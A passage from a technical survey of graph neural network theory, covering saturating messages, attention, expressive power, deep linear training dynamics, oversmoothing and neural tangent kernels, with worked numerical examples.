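Even in the ordinary CSBM, where averaging preserves the class signal, adding up the neighbours' features is not the best way to use them. A neighbour whose features reveal its own class with certainty is still uncertain evidence of the class of the node it links to, because some links join different classes.

Let a be the log-odds that a neighbour belongs to class +1 given its features, meaning the logarithm of the probability of class +1 divided by that of class −1. If a link joins nodes of the same class with probability h, this neighbour should add

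log [ (h eᵃ + 1 − h) / ((1 − h) eᵃ + h) ]

to the log-odds of the node itself. For small a, this is close to (2h − 1)a, so linear averaging is nearly right. For large a, it levels off at log(h/(1 − h)), or 1.39 for h = 0.8.

Suppose a node has one neighbour with log-odds of 10 and four with log-odds of −2. The linear approximation gives 0.6 × (10 − 8) = 1.2, which favours class +1. The exact formula gives 1.39 for the first neighbour and −0.99 for each of the others, for a total of −2.6, which clearly favours class −1. In the linear rule, the one neighbour with unusually clear features outweighs the other four.

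Wei, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Non-linearity in Graph Neural Networks from the Perspective of Bayesian Inference*, derived a version of this rule that uses ReLUs. With b = log(p/q), each neighbour contributes

ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b) − b.

For a homophilic graph, this leaves a unchanged between −b and b and caps it at −b or b outside that range. For a heterophilic graph it does the same with the opposite sign, and when p = q it is zero, so the neighbours have no effect on the node's classification. The rule that Wei and colleagues call optimal finds the most probable combination of classes for a node and its neighbours. Finding the most probable class of the node alone instead requires the smooth formula, which they mention as an alternative.

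The saturation is separate from any nonlinearity needed to compute *a* from the features. With Gaussian features, as in the CSBM, *a* is a linear function of the features. With Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values, the best rule also caps the contribution of each feature.

### When saturation pays

The cut-off has more effect when neighbours' log-odds exceed it more often. Let Δ now be the distance between the two class means. For h = 0.8, fewer than 1% of neighbours are beyond the cut-off if Δ/s = 0.5, so the nonlinear rule is almost linear. If Δ/s = 4, about 96% are beyond it, so nearly every neighbour adds or subtracts the same amount.

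Wei and colleagues' main theorem compares this rule with a linear one that gives the neighbours the best possible weight. It measures each rule by a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared difference between the average scores of the two classes divided by the variance within a class. The results for large graphs are:

- If Δ/s stays bounded, the two ratios are of the same order. If Δ/s is also much smaller than |log(p/q)|, they become equal.
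- If Δ/s grows with N, though more slowly than log N, the nonlinear rule's ratio becomes larger than the linear rule's by a factor that grows without limit.

Saturation therefore helps when the features are much more informative than the links. The theorem also assumes that the graph signal λ grows faster than log N. In that case both rules eventually classify every node correctly, so the theorem compares how quickly two very small errors shrink.

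In simulations with weak features and at least 100,000 nodes, the accuracies differed by less than 0.15 percentage points. On the links of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed with artificial Gaussian features, a clear gap appeared only when the features were very informative. With Laplace features and weak signals, transforming each node's own features nonlinearly helped more than saturating the messages, but saturation became important as the features improved.

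Part of the measured gap arises because the main experiments fixed the neighbours' weight in the linear baseline at 1 or −1. When Δ/s = 4 and each node has 100 neighbours with completely random links, a node's own features classify 98% of nodes correctly. Adding the neighbours' log-odds with weight 1 reduces this to about 54%, while the saturating rule ignores the neighbours and stays at 98%. But a linear rule with weight 0 would also reach 98%. Wei and colleagues report similar results for other fixed weights, but on a large graph any fixed nonzero weight lets the neighbours outweigh the node's own features.

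They also considered what happens when the direction between the class means rotates slightly between training and test data. Both rules lose the same amount of accuracy when features are weak, but when features are strong, the nonlinear rule's error increases by a negligible amount compared with the linear rule's. The tanh propagation that outperformed a linear version in the previous section also saturates, but it acts on a node's combined input, so one extreme neighbour can still outweigh the others.

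### Messages from further away

Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2023), in *Optimality of Message-Passing Architectures for Sparse Graphs*, extended the idea beyond direct neighbours. They consider graphs whose average degree and number of features stay fixed as N grows. The surroundings of almost every node in such a graph form a tree, with no closed loops. Their classifier adds up one message from every node within a chosen distance. For two classes, a node k links away contributes the saturating formula above, with h replaced by

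h_k = ½ (1 + (2h − 1)ᵏ),

the probability that two nodes k links apart share a class. For h = 0.8, the largest possible message is 1.39 at one link, 0.75 at two and 0.44 at three. When h = 0.5, all messages vanish and the classifier uses only the node's own features. As h approaches 1, the messages no longer saturate and it simply adds up the evidence from the whole neighbourhood. The classifier therefore moves between a network without a graph and plain averaging, depending on how reliable the links are.

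A GNN can carry out this rule for any number of classes and any distribution of features. An ordinary network estimates how likely a node's features are under each class, and a learned matrix of link probabilities between classes then determines the messages. On simulated graphs with 10,000 nodes and four features, the rule was more accurate than both a GCN and a network that didn't use the graph, except at the extremes, where it matched one of them. Baranwal and colleagues set the rule's parameters to their optimal values, so the test doesn't show whether a GNN would learn the rule.

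They prove the rule optimal among all classifiers that see only a node's surroundings up to a fixed distance. This holds for direct neighbours, but the proof for greater distances treats the other nodes as independent given the central node's class, which is not true in a tree. Consider a chain u–v–w with h = 0.8, where the features make it certain that v and w belong to class +1. Since w is connected to u only through v, whose class is already known, w adds no information about u. The rule nevertheless adds another 0.75 for w. If the log-odds from u's own features are −1.6, the correct total is −0.2, but the rule gives +0.5 and predicts the wrong class.

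Belief propagation avoids this error by passing evidence along one link at a time. Evidence from w first updates the belief about v, and the result then goes through the saturating function on its way to u. Duranthon and Zdeborová use this method in the algorithm they conjecture to be Bayes-optimal for the CSBM. When v sends a message to u, it leaves out whatever it received from u, so v does not send u's own evidence back to it. SGC has no such exclusion, so on the three-node path, two rounds of averaging returned part of node 1's feature to node 1 through node 2.

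The algorithm also has to learn the direction in which the class means differ, which the rules above take as known. It alternates between estimating this direction from its current guesses about the nodes' classes and updating those guesses, which lets it learn from unlabelled nodes too. About ten repetitions are usually enough, and a graph with 30,000 nodes and as many features takes about a minute on one processor core.

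### Attention changes the average itself

In the rules so far, the features determine what a neighbour contributes, but the contributions are just added up. An attention network multiplies the features by weights that depend on the features, so its output is nonlinear in those features even without a ReLU.

*Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple attention rule on the CSBM. Each node has one feature, with mean +m or −m and noise of standard deviation s. The rule weights a neighbour in proportion to eᵗ if its feature has the same sign as the node's, and to e⁻ᵗ if the signs differ. At t = 0 this is plain averaging, and at t = 1 a neighbour with the same sign counts 7.4 times as much as one with the opposite sign.

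Attention works well when features indicate a node's class clearly but links do not. If 11 of a node's 20 neighbours are in its own class and all features have the right sign, plain averaging preserves 10% of the class signal, while attention with t = 1 preserves 80%.

With noisy features, the same rule can make the neighbours useless. Let m/s = 0.2 and give each node 100 neighbours, 80 of them in its own class. The sign of a node's own feature is right 58% of the time, and plain averaging over the neighbours raises this to 88%. With t = 1, accuracy stays at 58%, even with more neighbours, because a node whose feature has the wrong sign gives most weight to neighbours with the same wrong sign, so the weighted average keeps that sign.

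Ma and colleagues proved both effects for large homophilic graphs whose average degree grows at least as fast as (log N)². Attention improves on plain averaging when h approaches 0.5 and m/s grows faster than √(log N), and stronger attention is then better. It hurts when h stays well above 0.5 and m/s shrinks towards zero. They offer only conjectures for most combinations in between. In the case where attention helps, the sign of a node's own feature already gives the right class for every node. The theorem therefore shows that attention can prevent the damage done by averaging over an uninformative graph, but not that it improves on using the features alone.

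Clear features also allow attention to delay oversmoothing. With h = 0.8, ten rounds of plain averaging leave only 0.6% of the distance between the classes, while ten rounds of attention with t = 2 leave 91% if all features have the right sign. Preserving the distance over a number of rounds proportional to N requires t to grow faster than √(log N). A 2024 paper by other researchers had concluded that attention does not resolve oversmoothing.

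Ma and colleagues' best network starts with plain averaging, which reduces the noise, and switches to strong attention once the features are clear enough to give reliable weights. This network can classify every node correctly even if m/s shrinks with N, as long as it shrinks more slowly than √(log N)/N^(1/3). A single attention layer has such a guarantee only if m/s grows faster than √(log N). In the proof, the rounds of plain averaging raise m/s to that level.

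They also added noise to the features of Citeseer, Cora and Pubmed. A two-layer attention network beat a GCN when there was little noise and fell behind as the noise increased, while a network with one plain layer followed by one attention layer stayed accurate at every noise level. The theory uses a fixed attention rule with no learned parameters, so it does not show how well a trained network would choose its weights.

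### Colours and walks

Nonlinear networks can also recognise arrangements of links that linear averaging cannot. Researchers usually compare this ability with that of the Weisfeiler-Leman test, which can show that two graphs differ. All nodes start with the same colour, or with colours that represent their features. In each round, a node gets a new colour that depends on its old one and on how many neighbours of each colour it has. If the two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour, the graphs differ.

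On the three-node path, the middle node gets a different colour from the two ends after one round, because it has two neighbours and they have one each. The test cannot distinguish a hexagon from a pair of separate triangles, because all six nodes in each graph have two neighbours and so keep the same colour in every round. Two papers from 2019 proved that GNNs which update each node from its neighbours cannot distinguish any two graphs that this test cannot, and that suitably designed ones can match it.

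Chen, Chen and Bruna (2020), in *On Graph Neural Networks versus Graph-Augmented MLPs*, asked how much of this ability is left when the propagation is linear. Their models may apply a neural network to each node's features before and after the averaging, so any limit they find also applies to SGC. Multiplying K times by the adjacency matrix gives

(Aᴷx)_i = the sum of x_j over all walks of K links from i to j,

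where a walk may use the same link more than once. On the path, A²x at node 1 is x₁ + x₃, from the walks 1–2–1 and 1–2–3. Normalisation only multiplies each walk by a weight that depends on the degrees along it. Linear propagation therefore counts walks according to their degrees and the feature at the far end.

Such counts don't show which distant nodes share an intermediate neighbour. Take a central node with two neighbours, A and B, each of which has two further neighbours. Two of the four outer nodes have feature 1 and all other nodes have 0. In one version, both 1s are next to A, and in the other, one is next to A and one is next to B. After two rounds of summing, the central node gets 2 in both versions. Its value is the same in both after any number of rounds, because all four outer nodes are connected to it in the same way. In a GNN, A and B can each compute ReLU(sum over neighbours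 − 1) before passing on the result. The central node then receives 1 in the first version and 0 in the second.

The gap widens quickly with depth. Chen and colleagues counted how many surroundings of a node each type of model can tell apart after K rounds, assuming that features take finitely many values and node degree is bounded. The logarithm of this number grows polynomially in K for linear propagation and at least exponentially for GNNs.

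Normalisation can remove information as simple as how many neighbours a node has. If all nodes have the same feature, SGC cannot distinguish a ring of four nodes from four nodes that are all linked to one another, because averaging equal values changes nothing. The Weisfeiler-Leman test separates them in one round by counting neighbours.

These examples are rare, since Chen and colleagues also proved that linear propagation with a suitable pair of matrices can distinguish almost all pairs of graphs. A fixed matrix can even distinguish some graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test cannot, if it marks which nodes are close by instead of counting walks. In a hexagon, five nodes lie within two links of any node, including the node itself, compared with three in a triangle. Constructing such a matrix is a nonlinear operation on the graph, but it takes place before training and involves no learned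 weights.

Structural differences also matter less when the features are detailed. *Graph-less Neural Networks* (2021) compares GNNs with networks that ignore the links and concludes that the gap in expressive power matters in practice only when the features take few distinct values. Cora has 1,433 word features, so most of its nodes can probably be distinguished without the graph. Molecules contain far fewer types of atom, so structure is likely to matter more for them, which fits SGC's poor scores on chemical compounds.

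### When a linear model can fit anything

Wang and Zhang's theorem from the first section seems to contradict this. Their linear GNN, which learns a polynomial filter, can produce any single column of predictions if the Laplacian has no repeated eigenvalues and the node features have a nonzero component along every eigenvector. Yet they also prove that this GNN, with a polynomial of degree K, gives the same prediction to any two nodes that have the same colour after K + 1 rounds of the Weisfeiler-Leman test.

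Both results hold because their conditions exclude the difficult graphs. Wang and Zhang show that if a graph meets these conditions, no symmetry preserves its features and the colouring test distinguishes all of its nodes. In the example with A and B, two outer nodes next to A with the same feature can swap places without changing the graph or its features, so the theorem does not apply.

Repeated eigenvalues can limit a filter even when all node features differ. The Laplacian of a triangle has the eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5. If the nodes have features 1, 2 and 4, a filter can change the mean of these values, but it must multiply every difference from the mean by the same factor, which may be negative. The score of the node with feature 2 therefore lies between the other two scores, and no threshold can separate this node from both of the others.

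Predicting several columns at once is harder because the same filter has to work for all of them. For instance, one column may need a filter that smooths, while another needs one that emphasises differences. If the features have a rank below N, as they always do when there are fewer features than nodes, a single filter cannot produce some combinations of two or more columns. Using a separate filter for each class solves this problem, and Wang and Zhang take this approach in JacobiConv, the linear model they built from their analysis.

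The theorem also puts no limit on the degree of the polynomial. Giving N eigenvalues N arbitrary factors may require a degree as high as N − 1, which is 2,707 on a graph the size of Cora. With enough rounds, a linear filter can fit even XOR labels on a suitable fixed graph, although the features are not linearly separable. It would do so by adjusting one eigenvector after another, without representing the rule that the class is the sign of a product. Unlike the network with absolute values, the filter therefore can't be expected to work on a new graph.

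A ReLU can loosen one of the conditions by creating patterns missing from the features. On the three-node path without self-loops, (1, 0, −1) is a single eigenvector, and a linear filter can only rescale it. A ReLU turns it into (1, 0, 0), which has components along all three eigenvectors. However, a ReLU cannot break a symmetry. With the feature (0, 1, 0), the two end nodes still have identical representations in every GNN of this type.

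Wang and Zhang found that real data rarely violate the conditions. In ten common datasets, no eigenvector was missing from the features, and on average less than 1% of the eigenvalues were repeated. They also replaced JacobiConv's linear treatment of the features with a two-layer ReLU network, which lowered accuracy on all ten datasets, by 4.4 points on average. They suggest overfitting as a reason. But the hidden layer had only as many units as there were classes, so it may have discarded useful information that a wider layer might have kept. The results on some datasets also varied widely between runs.

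## What does the linear model miss about training and depth?

A nonlinear network can represent more functions than a linear one, but this helps only if training finds the right weights. SGC avoids this problem by merging all weight matrices into one, which makes training convex but also removes the hidden layers, whose features change as a network learns. Comparing SGC with a deep linear GNN, which keeps the matrices separate, isolates the effect of merging them.

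### Same predictions, different route

A linear GNN with K layers computes

S^K X W₁ W₂ ⋯ W_K.

On Cora, which has seven classes, seven units per hidden layer are enough to write any SGC weight matrix as a product of the layers' weight matrices. The two models can therefore make the same predictions, but gradient descent updates them differently.

In the earlier example with the loss (ab − 1)², let both weights start at 0.1, so their product is 0.01. With very small training steps, a merged weight θ grows at the rate 2(1 − θ), which is highest at the start. The product ab grows at the rate 4ab(1 − ab), which is low at the start because the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight, which is still small. The merged weight is halfway to its target at time 0.34, when the product is only 0.04. The product then catches up, and both reach 0.99 at time 2.3.

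Separate weights also learn strong patterns before weak ones. Suppose a second pair of weights also starts at 0.1, but its product only has to reach 0.25. At time 1.5, merged weights have reached 95% of each target, while the products of the separate weights have reached 80% of the large target and 16% of the small one. If training stops early, as it usually does in practice, the two models make different predictions. With fewer labels than features, as on Cora, many weight matrices fit the labels perfectly, and the path training takes can also affect which one it reaches.

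### When deep linear training succeeds

Xu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a deep linear GNN reaches the lowest possible training loss even though its loss is not convex. They use squared error and infinitely small training steps. If "excess loss" means the training loss minus its lowest possible value, their first theorem is

excess loss at time T ≤ (excess loss at the start) · exp(−4uvT).

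The factor u is the square of the smallest singular value of the labelled nodes' averaged features, and it is positive if these features have full rank. The factor v measures how close the hidden weights come to losing information during training. If B is the product of the hidden weight matrices, v is the smallest eigenvalue BᵀB has at any time up to T.

In the example with two weights, u is 1 and v is 0.1² = 0.01. The theorem then guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of about 10,000 by time 230, but it actually falls that far by time 2.3.

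For v to be positive, every hidden layer must have at least as many units as there are features. Cora has 1,433 features, so each layer needs at least 1,433 units, compared with 16 in Kipf and Welling's network. Xu and colleagues trained linear networks of this width on Cora and Citeseer and found that u and v stayed positive until training converged. But their experiments on training speed used only 32 hidden units, which makes v 0, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those experiments.

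They also give a condition on the starting weights that is meant to ensure in advance that v is positive. It requires the hidden weights to stay away from zero in every network whose loss is no higher than at the start. Taken literally, no starting point meets this condition, because dividing the hidden weights by 1,000 and multiplying the output weights by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged. In the two-weight example, training cannot rescale the weights this way because a² − b² stays constant, so a corrected condition may exist. For now, the measured values of v are better evidence of whether v is positive.

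A second theorem covers linear GNNs with skip connections from every layer to the output. Their predictions combine the results of 0 to K rounds of averaging, so they can express more than SGC. Xu and colleagues show that the loss falls at a rate given by a sum of squares. Skip connections add more squares to this sum, so they speed up training unless the contributions of different layers cancel. Random labels slow training because they are nearly uncorrelated with the averaged features, which makes the gradients small.

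Experiments on Cora and Citeseer agreed with these predictions for both linear and ReLU networks. Six-layer networks also trained faster than two-layer ones. On Cora, the training curves of the linear and ReLU networks were very similar, and both approached zero loss. The deep linear GNN is therefore a reasonable model of how a GCN fits its training labels, though these results do not concern test error.

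### Recovering a known network

In *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent on Graph Neural Networks*, Awasthi, Das and Gollapudi (2021) asked whether gradient descent can train a GNN to match an unknown GNN of the same size that generated the targets. They used a fixed graph with random Gaussian features, and summed the output over all nodes to give one prediction for the whole graph. They minimised the loss averaged over all possible features, which is equivalent to having unlimited training data, so overfitting cannot occur.

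Their theorem for linear networks allows any number of rounds. All rounds share two weight matrices, W₁ for a node's own features and W₂ for the sum over its neighbours. The true matrices must be symmetric and positive definite, and training starts from identity matrices. To bring the loss below ε², gradient descent then needs a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), though this number grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If every node has d neighbours, the graph hardly matters, because the output simplifies to

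(W₁ + dW₂)^K · (sum of all node features).

The theorem for ReLU networks allows only one round. Training starts from random Gaussian weights, and the largest degree must grow more slowly than √N. With m hidden units, the number of steps is at most of order

N⁴m²(d + 1)/ε² · log(Nm/ε).

Making ε ten times smaller multiplies this limit by more than 100, whereas in the linear case it only adds a fixed number of steps. In simulations with 100 nodes, the linear networks converged much faster than the ReLU network. The ReLU network sped up when each node had close to 99 neighbours, a case the theorem excludes. With 99 neighbours, all nodes receive the same sum, and the problem reduces to learning separate ReLU units. Awasthi and colleagues left ReLU networks with several rounds as an open problem.

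### Smoothing with learned weights

SGC's averaging multiplies each pattern on the graph by a fixed factor. Each GCN layer also applies weights, which can enlarge the patterns that averaging has shrunk. *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (Oono and Suzuki, 2019) shows when the weights are too small to do so.

Call a representation fully smoothed if a node's values depend only on its degree and on which connected part of the graph it belongs to. Let κ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of S other than 1, and let w be the largest singular value of any weight matrix, meaning the most by which it can lengthen a vector. After K layers, the distance to the nearest fully smoothed representation is at most

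(wκ)^K · (distance at the start).

If wκ is below 1, all other differences between nodes vanish exponentially. Averaging multiplies a feature's distance from the smoothed pattern by at most κ, and the weights multiply it by at most w. The ReLU cannot increase this distance because the smoothed patterns have no negative entries. On the three-node path, for example, the feature (1, 0, −1) is 1.41 from the smoothed pattern, and a ReLU turns it into (1, 0, 0), which is 0.85 away. The path has κ = 1/2, so wκ is below 1 for any w below 2.

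Cora has κ = 0.9964, so the theorem's condition requires w to be below 1.0036. Under a common random initialisation, large square weight matrices typically start at about w = 2, far above this limit. Even with w = 1, the slowest pattern could take about 190 layers to halve. The theorem allows larger values of w on dense graphs, where averaging mixes the nodes faster. Oono and Suzuki therefore added random links to Cora, which raised the limit to 1.11. On this graph, GCNs with w above the limit were more accurate than those below it in almost all configurations. When they trained a three-layer network, w stayed above the limit.

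### How large weights preserve a difference

A deep linear GNN has separate weights in each layer, so it can reverse the smoothing with a much smaller ridge penalty on the squared weights than SGC. If the path has two features, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each round of averaging halves their difference, (1, 0, −1). After ten rounds, SGC needs a weight of 1,024 to restore the difference, while a deep linear GNN can double it in each of ten layers. The penalty is proportional to 1,024² = 1,048,576 for SGC and 10 × 2² = 40 for the deep linear GNN.

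A GCN can do the same despite its ReLUs. One hidden unit stores the positive part of the difference, (1, 0, 0), and another stores the negative part, (0, 0, 1). The next layer averages each part over neighbouring nodes, subtracts the second from the first and doubles the result, which restores (1, 0, −1). Repeating this layer keeps the two ends of the path distinguishable at any depth. Its weight matrix has w = 4, so wκ = 2 and the theorem's condition does not hold.

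This works only if the weights are very precise. Suppose the first layer subtracts 0.999 times the second feature instead of the whole feature. The result then contains a tiny amount of the smooth pattern. Averaging leaves this pattern unchanged, and the weights double it in every layer. After fifteen rounds, the values are about (10.4, 11.5, 8.4). The difference between the ends is still 2, but the smooth pattern now dominates. Large weights therefore escape Oono and Suzuki's bound on the absolute distance, but the nodes can still become more alike relative to the size of their values.

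### Rank collapse

*Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (Roth, 2025) divides this process into two parts. Each round amplifies the same patterns in every feature channel (shared component amplification), and over many rounds one pattern outgrows all others (component dominance). Together they cause rank collapse, in which the columns of the representation become almost multiples of one another or of a few patterns.

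Oversmoothing is the special case of rank collapse in which the surviving pattern is smooth. Rank collapse can also be useful, as in Duranthon and Zdeborová's centred model, where the surviving pattern can separate the two classes.

Roth traces some of the contradictory definitions of oversmoothing to a separate effect, in which small weights shrink the whole representation towards zero. Its distance to the smoothed patterns then shrinks too, even if the nodes remain distinguishable. For example, the values (0.001, 0, −0.001) are close to zero but still differ across all three nodes of the path. A measure of absolute distance, such as Oono and Suzuki's, does not separate this case from real smoothing.

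The two causes need different remedies. Roth shows that avoiding shared amplification requires several sets of links, each with its own weights, so that different channels can strengthen different patterns. To counter the dominance of one pattern, he returns to the original features in every round, as personalised PageRank does.

### Do deep GCNs fail because of smoothing?

In *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks*, Cong, Ramezani and Mahdavi (2021) argue that oversmoothing is not the main reason deep GCNs have poor accuracy. If oversmoothing made nodes indistinguishable, a deep GCN could not fit its training labels. But without dropout and weight decay, GCNs of every depth they tried reached high training accuracy on Cora. Deeper networks needed more training steps and did worse on nodes outside the training set.

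They also measured the representations directly and found that in untrained GCNs, the distance to the smoothed patterns shrank with depth, even though typical starting weights are too large for Oono and Suzuki's theorem to apply. This can happen because a random matrix stretches vectors by the full factor w in only a few directions, and the ReLU removes part of the signal. After 500 training steps, however, the distance grew with depth. Cong and colleagues found a similar contrast after dividing by the overall size of the representation. Nodes moved closer together with averaging alone, but when weights and ReLUs were included, the distances between them increased again beyond a certain depth.

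These results are good evidence that training can prevent a complete collapse, but they don't establish that the surviving differences help to classify new nodes. A network can fit a few labels using details specific to those nodes while smoothing removes information it would need for the others. The comparison also adds the weights and the ReLUs at the same time, so it doesn't separate their effects. A deep linear GNN, which has weights but no ReLUs, could separate them, since its weights can also enlarge differences.

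As an alternative explanation, Cong and colleagues propose that deep GCNs generalise poorly because they are sensitive to the choice of training nodes. They bound how much a prediction can change if one training node and one test node swap roles. The bound is proportional to

1 + (1 + a) + (1 + a)² + ⋯ + (1 + a)^(T − 1),

where T is the number of training steps and a depends on the step size and the network. For a = 0.01, five times as many steps, 500 instead of 100, make this sum about 84 times larger. Depth raises the bound through a and may also require more steps.

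The bound grows much too quickly with depth. It allows each round of averaging to enlarge a node's features by the square root of the largest degree, whereas in a linear GNN, all K rounds together can enlarge them by only about that factor in total. The bound still ranked several architectures correctly in a test on the CSBM. APPNP, which has no separate weights for each round, had a smaller gap between training and test error than the GCN, and a GCN with skip connections between successive layers had the largest gap. But with 750 labels and 1,000 features, even a linear model can fit the labels in this test perfectly, which makes overfitting particularly likely.

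Cong and colleagues' finding that deeper networks train more slowly seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, but a simple product of weights shows how both can be right. If K weights all equal 0.9, their product changes during training at a rate proportional to K · 0.9^(2(K − 1)). This expression equals 1 for one weight, 2.1 for six and 0.36 for 20, so in this case a few extra layers speed up training and many slow it down. Cong and colleagues' theorem gives a number of training steps that is sufficient for a deep network but may not be necessary, so it does not settle whether depth slows training.

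### Infinitely wide networks as a middle case

The neural tangent kernel, the limit of very wide networks described earlier, lies between SGC and a GCN because it is linear in the weights but nonlinear in the features.

The linearity arises because each weight in a very wide network hardly has to move. Suppose 10,000 hidden units each contribute to the output with a factor of 1/100, and the weights are about 1. Changing one weight per unit by 0.01 in the right direction changes the output by

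10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

During training, the output changes substantially while each hidden unit stays almost the same, so learning amounts to regression on features fixed by the random starting weights.

*Analysis of Convolutions, Non-linearity and Depth in Graph Neural Networks* (Sabanayagam, Esser and Ghoshdastidar, 2022) derived this kernel for node classification. For a linear GCN with K layers, the kernel simplifies to K times ZZᵀ, where Z = S^K X is the matrix of averaged features and ZZᵀ is the matrix that SGC uses in the second form of ridge regression. Apart from its random initial output, an infinitely wide linear GCN therefore follows the same training path as SGC, but K times as fast. The slow start and the preference for strong patterns in the earlier example disappear in this limit.

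### What the kernel shows about ReLUs, degrees and skip connections

To compare linear and ReLU networks, Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the random links of a two-class graph by their probabilities and give the nodes features that are unrelated to the classes. If h is the probability that a link stays within a class and all nodes have the same expected degree, the linear kernel's similarity between two nodes is proportional to

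1 + (2h − 1)^(2K) within a class, and 1 − (2h − 1)^(2K) between classes.

For h = 0.8 and K = 2, the contrast term is (2h − 1)^(2K) = 0.13 for a linear network, and the formula for a ReLU network gives 0.14. The linear network has the higher contrast at h = 0.95 (0.66 against 0.52), and the ReLU network has the higher contrast at h = 0.6 (0.0028 against 0.0016). Sabanayagam and colleagues conclude that linear networks capture the classes as well as ReLU networks when the classes are well separated. Trained networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers also performed similarly on Cora.

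The calculation leaves out the cases where a ReLU is most useful. The features carry no information about the classes, so there is no nonlinear rule, such as XOR, to learn from them. All nodes of a class also have the same averaged features, so any contrast above zero would allow perfect classification if there were no label noise. The contrast is only an indirect measure of performance on noisy data, and Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some trends in error and accuracy.

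They obtain clearer results about normalisation, using linear networks on graphs where some nodes have more links than others. If each node takes a plain mean over its neighbours, the kernel does not depend on the degrees. The GCN's usual normalisation multiplies the similarity of two nodes by the square root of the product of their degrees. In the example with h = 0.8, if one node has nine times as many links as the others, its similarity to a node of the other class rises from 0.87 to 2.6, far above the 1.13 for two ordinary nodes of the same class. On Cora, plain means also generally worked better for trained GCNs of different depths. The usual normalisation may be preferable if the graph has no communities and the task depends on how well connected each node is, because plain means remove this information.

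Skip connections keep the classes apart in very deep networks. Without them, the gap between same-class and different-class similarity after K rounds is proportional to K(2h − 1)^(2K). For h = 0.8, this is 0.36 after one round and 0.002 after eight. If every layer adds the input back before averaging, the gap approaches 0.56 on the same scale. The similarity common to all pairs keeps growing with depth, so the gap still shrinks relative to it. With plain means, however, this common part is the same for every node and acts only as an intercept.

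### Features that change during training

The kernel depends on the graph, the features and the architecture, but not on the labels. Two tasks on the same graph therefore have the same kernel, even if one depends on the words in a paper and the other on its citations. A network of ordinary width can adapt its hidden features to the task. For example, if a label depends on the product of two of Cora's 1,433 word features, training could increase the weights of those two inputs in a few hidden units. A model with a fixed kernel can't adjust its features this way, so it has to learn which of about a million products matters without that help.

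Hidden activations stay constant in the kernel limit, a result that *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) attributes to Yang and Hu. A different scaling of the weights and learning rates allows even infinitely wide networks to learn features. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) describes the fixed-kernel view as one that "intentionally suppresses feature learning", and analyses the trained network's features instead. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disagrees in part and shows that one can define features that do change in the kernel limit. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a feature, since many tiny changes in the weights can still have a large combined effect.

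*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (October 2026) measured how training changed the kernel of a network trained on materials data. It recomputed the kernel from the trained weights and found that training had brought many related materials closer together, even when their chemical compositions were very different. A few patterns accounted for most of the trained kernel.

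Awasthi and colleagues' theorem for one round with ReLUs is a limited result on feature learning in GNNs. The hidden weights start at random and move until the network closely matches the one that generated the data. A fixed kernel does not allow this movement, but the theorem assumes unlimited data. In their May 2026 survey, Ayday and colleagues cited recent work on how ordinary networks learn in high dimensions and wrote that there were no similar studies on GNNs.

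Linear models have not yet explained several observations about trained nonlinear GNNs. In Cong and colleagues' experiments, training a deep GCN produced weights large enough to counteract smoothing. The theory of deep linear GNNs allows such weights but does not predict that training will produce them. The exact formulas for test error cover only one trained layer, so they cannot explain why test accuracy falls with depth while training accuracy stays high. They also do not explain why more layers helped the tanh version of the opinion-based GNN described earlier but hurt the linear version.
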